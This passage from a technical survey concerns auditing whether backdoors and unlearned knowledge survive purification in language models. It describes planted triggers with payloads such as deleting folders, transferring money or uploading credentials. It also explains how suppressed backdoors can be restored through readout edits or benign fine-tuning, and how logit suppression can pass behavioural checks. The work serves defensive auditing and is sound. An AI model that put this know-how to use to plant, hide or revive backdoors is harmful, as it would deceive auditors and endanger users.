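If so, the low removal scores partly reflect a problem with the measure. For a property with two values, INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that the probe still gave one value a probability of about 83% on average. A probe that gave "singular" that probability on every sentence would also have a completeness of 0.33, even though its answers would contain no information about whether the subject was really singular. An auditor should therefore also check whether the probe's answers are right.

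Backdoors suit counterfactual edits because every triggered prompt has a natural counterpart. The auditor can remove `# |TEST MODE|` from the file, or replace it with `# |DEMO MODE|`, and set the activation on the triggered prompt to match what the model computes for the changed file. If this edit stops the payload in the original backdoored model, it removes enough of the trigger signal there to change behavior, and a null result in the purified model is stronger evidence that the backdoor is no longer used. But clean fine-tuning may have moved the signal to a place that the edit doesn't reach.

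### Choosing a replacement value

Ablating a head or a neuron also requires choosing what to replace its output with. Zero ablation is based on the assumption that zero is a neutral value for the component, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect this. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later layers input unlike anything from their training.

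Mean ablation relies on later layers treating the average as neutral. They did not in the toy network, where the average of +1 and −1 was a value that never occurred. Resampling from another prompt always gives a realistic value for the component, but the donor prompt must lack whatever the auditor wants to remove, and the combination of activations from two prompts may still be unusual. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) instead uses the constant that harms the model least. This choice is justified only if a component matters just to the extent that no constant can replace it.

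Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these choices on one scale. They worked with true and false statements, but the idea carries over to prompts with and without a trigger. If a neuron's activation is $a_T$ with the trigger and $a_C$ without it, replacing it with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2v-(a_T+a_C)}{a_T-a_C}$$

The dose is 1 if the activation keeps its triggered value, −1 if it takes its clean value, and 0 at the midpoint. The table applies the formula to three made-up neurons.

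| Activation with / without trigger | Dose from zero | Dose from balanced mean | Dose from clean counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 / −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 10.5 / 9.5 | −20 | 0 | −1 |

Zeroing the neuron in the top row removes the trigger's effect exactly. In the middle row, it leaves the neuron halfway between its clean and triggered values, which may be enough to still produce the payload. In the bottom row, it pushes the neuron far outside its normal range, so any change in the output may have little to do with the trigger. Using the balanced mean instead removes only half of the trigger's effect on the activation in every row. The clean counterpart is the best default for a backdoor test because it removes all of that effect in every row.

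### Self-repair

A complete and selective ablation of one component can still have no effect if other components compensate. *The Hydra Effect* reported this self-repair in 2023, in a language model recalling facts. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation by comparing a head's direct contribution with the effect of ablating it:

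$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 2 to a token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up the other 1.5, which is called self-repair. Self-repair occurred for many heads in Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, though it was imperfect. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, where no later layer could compensate.

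Part of their explanation is the rescaling just before the output. The model divides the residual stream by its size, so when an ablation shrinks the stream, what remains contributes more to the logits. Suppose a token's logit is 5, a head contributes 1 of that, and removing the head shrinks the stream by 10%. The remaining 4 becomes about 4.4, so the logit falls by about 0.6 instead of 1.

Backup components are a more serious problem for an auditor. If two heads each supply the payload's signal and the output depends on the stronger one, ablating either head alone may change nothing, although ablating both stops the payload. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows how poorly single ablations can identify such heads. In GPT-2 small, three heads normally supply the right name in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Earlier work had identified eight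 backups for them. Ranking the other 141 heads by the effect of ablating each one alone barely separated the backups from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.60. Ranking them by how much that effect grew once the three main heads were ablated raised the AUROC to 0.94.

In Khilar's backdoor, no block of four layers was necessary but the first eight layers together were, so it may have had similar backups. Testing every combination of components is impractical, since a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 523,776 pairs of heads alone. An auditor can instead ablate the strongest components, measure the remaining ones again, and repeat.

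Newer studies have found compensation in other models too. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt in GPT-2 XL, and the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Just over half of this came from components other than the ablated heads and a known group of suppressing heads. Compensation also occurred in Pythia-410M when the experimenters stored the heads' weights at lower precision instead of ablating them. Clean fine-tuning that damages a backdoor's route without destroying it might therefore also trigger compensation.

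Ahmad and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and reached a different view of what self-repair is. They argue that the compensating components don't switch on after an ablation. Many of them oppose the main signal all the time, and when the signal weakens, so does their opposition. For each direction $r$ in the later layers, they fitted

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

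where $E_r$ is its contribution to the right answer and $\lambda$ is the dose applied to the neurons that carry the main signal. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ makes the direction a counterweight. Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited, which suggests a smaller role for it than in Rushing and Nanda's account.

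The lines also predicted the effects of doses between those used to fit them, so a component that suddenly switches on is a poor explanation for these results. But the experiment used a single true/false task, and the directions were chosen for their links to words such as "true" and "false". All the models in these self-repair studies date from 2024 or earlier, and none had a planted backdoor, so it is still unknown how current models compensate for a damaged backdoor.

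Ablating a working route in a purified model could leave the output unchanged if a later component cancels the route's effect. In the earlier example, an old route adds 6 to the payload's logit and a later component subtracts 6. If the later component detects the trigger independently, ablating the route lowers the logit by 6. If it responds to the route's signal instead, ablating the route removes both contributions and the logit doesn't change. In that case, an auditor could detect the route by holding the later component at its original value during the ablation, which would lower the logit by 6.

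### When a patch creates the effect

Interventions can also make an unused trace look used. To patch along a single direction $v$, the auditor changes only that part of a clean activation $h_C$ to match a triggered one $h_T$:

$$h_{\text{patched}}=h_C+\big(v^{\top}h_T-v^{\top}h_C\big)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching an activation along one direction can change the output even when the model doesn't use the information being patched. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the payload's logit equals the second. The activation is $(4,0)$ with the trigger and $(0,0)$ without it. The trigger changes only the first coordinate, which no later computation uses, so copying the whole activation into a clean run has no effect. But the two activations differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, so patching only in that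 direction adds $(2,2)$ to the clean activation and raises the logit by 2.

The direction $v$ combines two other directions. One responds to the trigger but has no effect, and the other has an effect but doesn't respond to the trigger. Patching along $v$ activates what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway. They argue that MLPs are especially prone to this, because an MLP's hidden layer is usually several times wider than the residual stream and most directions in it never reach the output.

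They found such a direction in an MLP layer that earlier researchers had judged almost irrelevant to the name-completion task. They located it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired output. They also found a direction in the residual stream that seemed to represent the feature the model used, so their criticism doesn't apply to every patch along a direction.

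A purified model may meet both conditions for the illusion. A detector still responds to the trigger even if the rest of the model no longer uses its output, and almost any model has some direction that makes the payload's tokens more likely. An auditor who trains a direction to restore the payload could therefore find one whether or not the original backdoor pathway still works.

The same mathematics is also consistent with the activation containing two real pathways that normally cancel, with the patch changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely, because their results suggest that such pairs would have to exist in nearly every MLP layer between two components that share a feature. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed the dormant-pathway interpretation in a 2024 reply.

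Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a way to make progress without settling that argument, by comparing each learned patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. For small changes, the effect on the output is about $w^{\top}\Delta$, where $\Delta=h_T-h_C$ and $w$ is the gradient of the output. Splitting $\Delta$ into a part along $v$ and the rest gives

$$w^{\top}\Delta=w^{\top}vv^{\top}\Delta+w^{\top}(I-vv^{\top})\Delta$$

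The part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the example, the effect along $v$ is +2 and the effect of the rest is −2, so the whole has no effect.

They often found such excesses. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one learned direction just before the output changed the answer on a film-review task three times as much as patching the whole activation did. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead of to maximize the effect. This result held across fourteen models. A large effect from a learned direction may therefore come mostly from the training objective.

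Whole-activation patching is a good check against this error, but it isn't enough for a purified backdoor. Pathways that cancel each other may be unlikely in an ordinary model, but clean fine-tuning could create them by teaching the model to counteract the backdoor's old pathway. The auditor should also run the same search on a reference model. If the search finds an equally strong direction there, the direction in the purified model isn't evidence of a surviving backdoor.

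### One trigger, several payloads

An intervention can reveal effects only on the prompts and outputs that the auditor measures. It can therefore miss changes such as rerouting, in which an old trigger sets off a new payload. Huang and colleagues planted one backdoor in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model acting as a tool-using agent, then added a second by further training, with a different trigger and payload. The triggers included the user's location, a range of IP addresses and the language of the request, and the payloads included deleting a folder and transferring money. The second backdoor failed to install in 15 of 115 experiments. The other 100 ended as follows:

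| Outcome for the old backdoor | Experiments | What they measured on the old trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | Old payload below 5%, little recognition |
| Rerouted | 19 | Old payload at most 5%, recognition phrase at least 50% |
| Persistent | 15 | Old payload at least 50% |
| Partial | 10 | Anything in between |

The labels are somewhat misleading. A case could count as rerouted because the model still recognised the old trigger, even if the new payload rarely appeared. In only 8 of the 19 did the old trigger produce the new payload at least half the time. In some "erased" cases, the recognition phrase had disappeared but the old trigger still set off the new payload. An ablation scored only by the old payload would show no effect in any of these models.

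The results suggest that backdoors with similar triggers can share a route. Among the rerouted cases, the old trigger produced the new payload 58% of the time on average when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, and 23% when they were of different types. No old backdoor persisted after the model learned a new one with the same type of trigger. But the experimenters had made all language triggers produce the same phrase, "Language trigger detected!", before the malicious action. The later training may have changed only what followed that phrase, so two backdoors from unrelated attackers might not share a route.

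If the auditor supplies the phrase in a causal test and scores only the action that follows, ablating the trigger detector may have no effect, because the phrase alone is enough to start the action. The test should start before the phrase and cover the whole response.

Two backdoors that behave the same can also differ in how well they survive later training. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had persisted through such training with an ASR of 54% to 77% and planted them again, using example sessions written by a different model. The new versions also started at 100% ASR, but the same later training erased four of the five. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the examples used to install a backdoor affect its internal route in ways that ASR doesn't measure.

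They also applied the J-lens to a model after training away the second backdoor. The J-lens estimates how strongly an activation at each layer promotes each possible output token. Given the old trigger, the model behaved normally, but words related to the backdoor were still among the top ten in some layers. This is weak evidence that the model still recognised the trigger. Such words had also been prominent for harmless IP addresses before the backdoor was trained away, so they may not have been specific to the trigger.

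### Unlearning one trigger and losing others

Training a model to ignore one trigger can also stop other backdoors that the training did not target. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tested this with eight backdoors in each of six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The payloads switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or inserted "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The Gaperon models had their language backdoors from pretraining.

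To remove a backdoor, the experimenters added its trigger to 1% of the training texts and left the normal continuation unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors this way also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor barely affected it. A control model trained for the same number of steps without any triggers kept its backdoors, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the suppression. In every model, removing other kinds of backdoor had little effect on the two name backdoors.

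To explain which removals transferred, the experimenters introduced the cross activation shift distance (CASD). They ran each model on prompts with the trigger of interest and measured how far a given removal had moved the output of every attention head and MLP at the last token. If $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ is the average distance that removal $i$ moved component $\ell$, then

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_{\ell}\left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|$$

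A small distance means that two removals changed the same components by similar amounts. For the French backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, they compared every other removal with the direct removal of French. Removals closer to the direct one left a lower French ASR, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between distance and ASR. The ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. The correlation across all eight backdoors was weaker in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, at 0.72.

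The correlation is less informative about shared routes than it looks. CASD compares only the sizes of the changes, so if two removals move a component equally far in opposite directions, their distance for that component is zero. A low CASD could also be a result of the suppression instead of its cause. Once a removal stops the French output, activations near the end of the model will probably change in much the same way as after a direct removal, because both models are now about to write English. Leaving out the late layers would reduce this problem.

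Even if the removals changed the same components in the same way, the old backdoors might not have shared a route. The training might have taught the model to ignore any sequence of three odd words, which would suppress several separate routes at once. The experimenters raise this possibility, and to test it they replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, while removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. This doesn't settle the question, because they tested only one such pair of backdoors and did not expect strong transfer between them.

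Patching could help separate the two explanations. Suppose removing the German backdoor has also stopped the French one. The auditor could run the original model on the French trigger and copy its activations into the purified model at successive layers. If training had added an early filter for odd phrases, copying activations from just after the filter should restore the French output. If training had instead damaged a late route that both backdoors used, copying from the same early layer should have little effect.

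### The claim that interventions can support

A more complete intervention isn't always more informative. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that replacing the activations at every position of one layer has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, provided the two prompts have the same length and line up token by token. Patching an entire layer with activations from a clean prompt therefore gives the same result as running the clean prompt. The internal test adds information only when the auditor patches part of a layer, combines ablations, or copies activations between the original and purified models.

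For a set of components $S$ in model $M$, the auditor can measure

$$E_M(S)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[z_M(x_i)-z_M\big(x_i;\,h_S\leftarrow h_S(x_i')\big)\Big]$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt with the trigger, $x_i'$ is its clean counterpart, and $z_M$ is the payload's score. The purified model passes for those components if $E_M(S)$ differs from the reference model's value by less than a margin chosen in advance. Because of sampling error, the whole confidence interval for the difference should fall within that margin. A difference that merely fails to reach statistical significance could come from having too few prompts. The auditor should also repeat the test with scores for other behaviours, to catch rerouting, and examine different types of prompt separately so that opposite effects don't cancel.

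The prompts should include both the exact trigger and variants of it, since the Latin trigger in Gaperon worked in almost any word order. Suppose the purified model passes on all of them, including in tests with groups of components and with possible counterweights held fixed. If the same interventions stop the payload in the original model, the auditor can claim that, on these kinds of prompt, the tested components no longer contribute to the measured behaviours by more than the stated margin.

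That claim doesn't cover triggers the auditor has never seen or weights that have no effect on any current input. The toy network with its detector cut had such a weight, and one training step restored its payload.

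## Does fast relearning show that the backdoor survived?

When retraining quickly restores a payload, as it did in most of the classifiers that Min and colleagues had purified, part of the backdoor may have survived. But the model might learn any backdoor quickly, in which case fast relearning is not evidence that any of the original backdoor survived.

### How little room the test leaves

Installing a new backdoor takes very little data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and datasets grow. The pretraining runs ranged from 600 million parameters and 6 billion tokens to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a share of the largest dataset about 43 times smaller than of the smallest. Fine-tuning showed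 the same pattern.

A tester therefore can't assume that a large reference model will learn the backdoor slowly. Fu and Gao's untouched base model caught up with the purified one on its second pass through the poisoned examples. If the reference needs only two steps, the only possible positive value for savings is 50%, whereas if it needs 40, savings can be measured in increments of 2.5 percentage points.

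The tester can widen this range by lowering the learning rate for both models or by diluting the poisoned examples with clean ones, as Min and colleagues did. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) scores unlearned models by how long relearning takes to converge, and also found that the step size must be chosen carefully. Its methods aim to make that delay as long as possible, so slow relearning in a model trained this way may reflect resistance to retraining more than a loss of information.

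### New triggers and new payloads

Comparing the purified model with a reference model given the same retraining shows whether the purified model learns the backdoor unusually fast, but not why. The purified model might have kept its trigger detector or its payload generator, or its weights might have become easier to train. Retraining both models on other combinations of trigger and payload can distinguish between these explanations.

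The toy network shows how. Suppose a new trigger has its own detector weight, 0.1, and feeds the same hidden unit as the old one. A new payload has its own output, which starts from the same logit and reads the hidden unit with a weight of 0.1. Retraining with the same rule as before takes the following numbers of steps:

| Network | Old trigger, old payload | New trigger, old payload | Old trigger, new payload | New trigger, new payload |
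|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout cut | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Detector cut | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Reference | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The readout-cut network learns quickly only with the old trigger, whichever payload it has to produce, so its advantage comes from the detector. The detector-cut network learns the old payload equally fast with either trigger, so its advantage comes from the payload generator. If a purified model also learned the new trigger and new payload faster than the reference, some of its speed would be unrelated to the backdoor.

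The tester should measure both payloads in every run. When the network whose detector was cut is trained on the old trigger paired with the new payload, it also rebuilds its detector. The old payload then returns after four steps, two steps before the network learns the new one.

In a language model, the new trigger should match the old one in length and rarity but not resemble it too closely, because a leftover detector for `# |TEST MODE|` might also respond to `# |DEMO MODE|`. Several new triggers are better than one, because some phrases are easier to learn than others.

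Most published tests have used only the reference model, as Min and colleagues and Fu and Gao did for backdoors and Kodama and colleagues did for unlearned networks. A brief search found no relearning test on a purified backdoor that paired a new trigger with the old payload, or the old trigger with a new payload, though one may exist. Huang and colleagues' rerouting experiments came closest, but they recorded each model's final state, not how fast it got there compared with a reference.

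Another control is to leave both the trigger and the payload out of the retraining data. If the payload still returns, the link between the two was almost certainly in the weights, and no reference model is needed to conclude this. The pirate models are an accidental example. Most deliberate tests of this kind come from research on unlearning facts, where the retraining data leaves out the answers. That research also offers several explanations of why relearning is fast.

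### Neurons that hide an answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, made two 3-billion-parameter chat models unlearn facts about celebrities. They then retrained each model on 10% or 30% of those facts and tested it on the rest. In a separate test, they retrained it on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. Accuracy on the unlearned facts was 0% before retraining. The table shows Llama-3.2's accuracy after retraining, in per cent. Its accuracy before unlearning was 91.92%.

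| Unlearning method | Retrained on 10% of facts | On 30% of facts | On ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.42 | 73.33 | 16.71 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on retained facts | 48.13 | 54.76 | 33.33 |
| Representation misdirection | 52.63 | 75.53 | 14.29 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 18.33 | 18.75 | 18.62 |
| Their own method | 14.81 | 14.29 | 13.33 |

To explain the recovery, they estimated each neuron's contribution to the right answer $y$ as

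$$A=h\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h}$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation. A positive value means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative value means that it works against it. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, the positive contributions should have shrunk. With most methods, the larger change was that negative contributions grew. Yang and colleagues conclude that unlearning had mostly added neurons that hide the answer. Their own method penalises this growth, so the model has to weaken the supporting neurons instead.

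If the same few neurons suppress many facts, retraining on some of those facts would weaken the suppression of all of them. A backdoor could return in the same way after purification. If clean fine-tuning has trained a later layer to cancel the effect of a backdoor pathway that is still active, retraining on poisoned examples only has to undo the cancellation.

The formula estimates the effect of removing a neuron by assuming that the effect is linear, so its estimates are weaker evidence than an ablation. Yang and colleagues also did not retrain a model that had never known the facts. Without that comparison, recovery rates of 13% to 19% are hard to interpret, because a model can get some answers about celebrities right by guessing. Guessing is much less likely to explain a rate of 68%.

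### Data that share a format with the lost answers

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR to test which harmless data bring back unlearned knowledge. For models that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, the retraining texts were a description of Harry, general material about wizards and magic, and passages of Lorem ipsum, a meaningless Latin filler text. Texts more closely related to the books seemed to restore more knowledge.

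Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the sets in that comparison differed in size, so one pass through a larger set gave the model more training steps. When they gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best result for each, related text lost most of its advantage. Lorem ipsum restored about as much Harry Potter knowledge as the description of Harry did. Their score measured how closely the retrained model's wording matched the original model's answers, so part of the rise could reflect a general return to normal writing.

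Their next experiment avoids this problem by using names that a model couldn't guess. A 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, and they made it unlearn ten of the authors. The test asked for those authors' full names and accepted only exact answers. They retrained the model on one of two sets:

- Other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The example that Yoon and colleagues give contains the author's full name.
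- Questions asking for the full names of different authors, in the same format as the test questions.

They measured the similarity of two sentences as

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the number of single-character edits that turn one sentence into the other. The name questions had an average similarity of 0.4513 to the test questions, compared with 0.2349 for the other questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, retraining on the same authors restored nothing, while a few updates on the similarly worded questions brought the lost names back. The pattern held for two other unlearning methods. Internally, the similarly worded questions also produced activations and gradients closer to those of the test questions.

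The lost names must therefore have survived in the weights. The unlearning had apparently blocked the model from answering questions in this format, and training on the harmless data removed the block. A company that fine-tunes a purified coding agent on ordinary file uploads might likewise restore a backdoor behavior of uploading credentials, even if the trigger never appears in its data. No one seems to have tested this on a backdoor. A relearning test without the trigger should at least include harmless data that resemble the payload.

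### Large and small components of the activations

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in the model's activations. They recorded the MLP activations of Llama-3.1 8B on the text it was to forget, then found the directions along which those activations varied most. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

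Unlearning by gradient ascent mainly changed the dominant components. Retraining then reversed those changes, often by more than 90%, but reversed much less of the change in the minor components. Under a linear approximation of training, Xiao and colleagues derive the share of the change that retraining reverses along component $k$ as

$$R_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change in the larger component, it has reversed only about 2% in the smaller one.

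This suggests making unlearning last by targeting the minor components. The table gives accuracy in per cent on hazardous cybersecurity questions. The original model scored 57.6%, and guessing among four options would score 25%. Retraining used other questions that the model had also unlearned. The basic method pushes the MLPs' outputs away from their original directions. The gradient filter, an existing technique, removes dominant components from each update.

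| Method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| With minor-component loss | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| With gradient filter | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| With both | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Combining the new loss with the filter worked well, but the loss alone lowered accuracy after retraining by less than 4 points, so most of the effect came from the filter. The filter's success fits the theory because the filter also steers changes away from dominant components. However, the weak result for the loss alone suggests that the components a loss targets are a poor guide to where the weights change.

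The theory may also explain why clean fine-tuning leaves backdoors intact. On clean data, activations hardly vary along a direction that responds only to the trigger, so training should barely change that direction. When some prompts in a retraining set contain the trigger, activations may vary a lot along it, so the model can adjust it quickly. This is an extrapolation, since Xiao and colleagues studied facts rather than backdoors, and their theory assumes that the two datasets share their dominant components.

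*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) concludes that how well an unlearned language model resists relearning depends on which weights the unlearning changed, not only on how far they moved. This qualifies Min and colleagues' explanation, which relied on distance from the backdoored model. The paper's proposed measure helps distinguish methods that edit selected weights from those that change nearly all weights, but it works less well for ranking methods that change nearly all weights.

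### A signal below the threshold

In a small enough network, it is possible to see exactly what suppression leaves behind. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained autoencoders to compress 16 input features into four hidden numbers and then reconstruct them. They next trained each network to stop reporting one feature, B, while they kept the encoder fixed. When B is the only feature in the input, its output is

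$$y_B=\max(0,\;q\,m+b)$$

where $m$ is the strength of B, $q$ is how strongly the output responds to it, and $b$ is a bias. With $q=0.8$ and $b=-1$, for example, the output is 0 for every strength up to 1, although a stronger B still brings the sum closer to the threshold. Changing $b$ back to 0 makes the output $0.8m$.

One experiment used 100 networks in which B shared a hidden direction with another feature, A, but pointed the opposite way along it. Suppression left $q$ positive in all 100 networks, but the output then detected B with an AUROC of 0.505, which is close to guessing. Restoring the single bias to its earlier value raised the AUROC to 0.815. The recovery was incomplete, since at a threshold that gave about 1% false positives, the output detected B only 35.5% of the time.

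Another edit, which replaced the suppressed score with its absolute value, made B's output larger without restoring the ability to detect B. AUROC fell to 0.159 because the output responded more strongly to A alone than to B alone. A relearning test can go wrong in the same way if it counts payloads only on triggered prompts. A rise in ASR counts as the return of a backdoor only if the false triggering rate stays low.

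The experiment in which they let the encoder change is more relevant to clean fine-tuning. They trained only the other 15 outputs, so the loss did not depend on B's output. When B still appeared in the inputs, the length of its vector in the hidden layer fell from 0.2000 to 0.0025, because B interfered with the reconstruction of the other features. The length stayed at exactly 0.2000 when they set B to zero in every input.

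Clean fine-tuning resembles the case where B is always zero, as it did in the toy network. In a language model, the detector probably uses weights that also process ordinary text, so it may decay as those weights change. The experiment still suggests that a defender who knows the trigger should include it in the training data with normal answers, as exact purification does. Even when B's vector had almost vanished, a nonlinear probe detected B with an AUROC of 0.718, although adding a little noise to the hidden layer reduced this to chance.

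Slow decay of this kind occurs in transformers. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* fine-tuned networks on text that used only half the rules of an artificial grammar. The networks soon stopped using the deleted rules, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt for orders of magnitude more training steps. The time until a network stopped using a rule was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until it lost the internal representation was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. If backdoors follow the same pattern, a developer who stops fine-tuning when ASR reaches zero stops much too early to remove the backdoor's internal representation.

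### Restoring a behaviour through the readout alone

When the last layer still represents the trigger, the payload can return without any change to earlier layers. Suppose a linear probe $a^{\top}h+d$ on the last layer's activation gives at least 1 on every triggered prompt and at most −1 on every clean one. An attacker can add $k$ times the probe to the logit of the payload's token:

$$z'_{\text{payload}}=z_{\text{payload}}+k\,(a^{\top}h+d)$$

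The token's logit rises by at least $k$ on triggered prompts and falls by at least $k$ on clean ones. With a large enough $k$, the token always has the highest logit when the trigger is present. The edit changes only one row of the output weights and one bias, but it also makes the token rarer in ordinary text. A payload of many tokens would need a similar signal at every step.

Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, restored forgotten categories in image classifiers in much this way. The networks had no backdoors, but each had learned the ten categories of CIFAR-10 and then unlearned one. The researchers passed five images from the forgotten category through the network, averaged their last-layer activations to get a prototype $p$, and used $p/\lVert p\rVert$ as the new readout weights for that category. They blended these with the existing weights so that accuracy on the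 other categories fell by no more than about 1 point. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten category for some of the methods they tested.

| How the network lost the category | Before the edit (%) | After the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch without it | 0.00 | 58.70 |
| Boundary Expand | 0.00 | 99.98 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 95.34 |
| DELETE | 0.00 | 83.84 |
| Random labels | 0.84 | 64.08 |
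| NegGrad | 0.18 | 2.54 |
| Spotter, their own method | 0.00 | 0.24 |

In the top row, a network that had never seen the category still recognised 58.70% of its images after the edit, because features learned for other categories also grouped these images together. Only recovery beyond that level suggests that something survived. The excess is about 41 points for Boundary Expand and 25 for DELETE, but only 5 for random labels. Without this baseline, random labels would have looked like a clear failure.

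Spotter ends up far below the reference because it is designed to scatter the lost category's activations, which makes the category harder to restore than in a network that never learned it. A defender may welcome this, but the resulting network differs from one that never learned the category.

Ha and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on a few images for one epoch, and it mostly failed to restore the lost categories. A tester using only that method would have concluded that the information was gone.

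Readable information makes restoration easy, but a trigger that no probe can read doesn't make relearning slow, as the detector-cut toy network showed.

### Distillation and filtered training data

If leftover weights make relearning fast, starting from random weights should slow it down. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested this on small language tasks and arithmetic. It first suppressed a skill in a teacher model with one of three unlearning methods. It then trained a student with random weights to imitate the teacher on the original pretraining data, for as many updates as the original pretraining. The paper compared relearning in the suppressed teacher, the student, and a gold-standard model pretrained on data without the skill. It concludes that distillation makes unlearning harder to reverse.

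Kodama and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion, since the student relearned more slowly than the unlearned networks. Starting from random weights seems to matter, because Rupa and Andy's imitating network started from the original weights and kept a readable trace of the memorised text.

Distilling a backdoored model on clean text gives the student no examples of the trigger from which to learn a detector. The student would still learn ordinary skills such as writing French or uploading files, so it might learn a new backdoor as fast as any clean model. Distillation also takes nearly as much compute as training the model again.

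Filtering the pretraining data prevents the backdoor from forming only if the filter catches enough of the poison. Suppose a backdoor needs $N$ poisoned documents and the attacker has planted $M$. The filter then has to remove more than a fraction $1-N/M$ of them. If the attacker planted ten times as many as necessary, the filter has to catch over 90%. If $N$ stays nearly constant as datasets grow, a larger corpus doesn't allow the filter to miss more poisoned documents.

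### Certifying removal without a reference

Few developers can afford to train a second model just to check the first. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested how much a developer can certify without one. They taught invented facts to nine small and mid-sized language models, with five runs each, then applied various unlearning methods to some of the facts. To check the certificates, they also trained a reference model for each of the 45 runs on the same data without the facts to be forgotten.

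One certificate required a model to show no sign of the forgotten facts when tested with new wording, to predict the retained facts well, and to return close to its original state after relearning the forgotten ones. The reference model met all three conditions in only 1 of 45 runs, partly because of the thresholds. Even the original model failed the condition on retained facts in 41 runs. Relearning also changed models in unrelated ways. When Yang and Yeung retrained the original model on facts it had already learned, it drifted past the limit in 31 runs, and longer retraining increased the drift. A slow or incomplete return in a relearning test may therefore result from the retraining itself.

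The reference model also varies between training runs. Retraining it from scratch with the same recipe typically changed its loss on individual forgotten facts by up to 0.93 nats, and by up to 2.92 nats in one family of models. A smaller difference between a model and its reference is therefore not evidence that anything survived.

A simpler screen worked better. It compared the model's loss on the forgotten facts with its loss on similar invented facts it had never been taught, and it rejected the original model in all 45 runs and accepted the reference in 44. But Yang and Yeung also tried leaving the knowledge in place and subtracting 10 from the logits of the forgotten answers. In 12 of 45 runs, the suppressed model passed every test in a wider set that only involved running the model. They note that detecting this suppression would require a relearning test or access to the model's internals,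 which is a good argument for the recoverability criterion.

They also prove that, under their assumptions, a developer without a reference can reliably choose a properly unlearned model only if the reference's performance on the forgotten facts can be worked out from other measurements. This condition fails when a model can infer those facts from what it retains. With the fictitious authors that Yoon and colleagues also used, the real reference had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, because their style made them partly predictable, compared with about 8 on new questions. The screen therefore rejected every unlearned model, however good it was.

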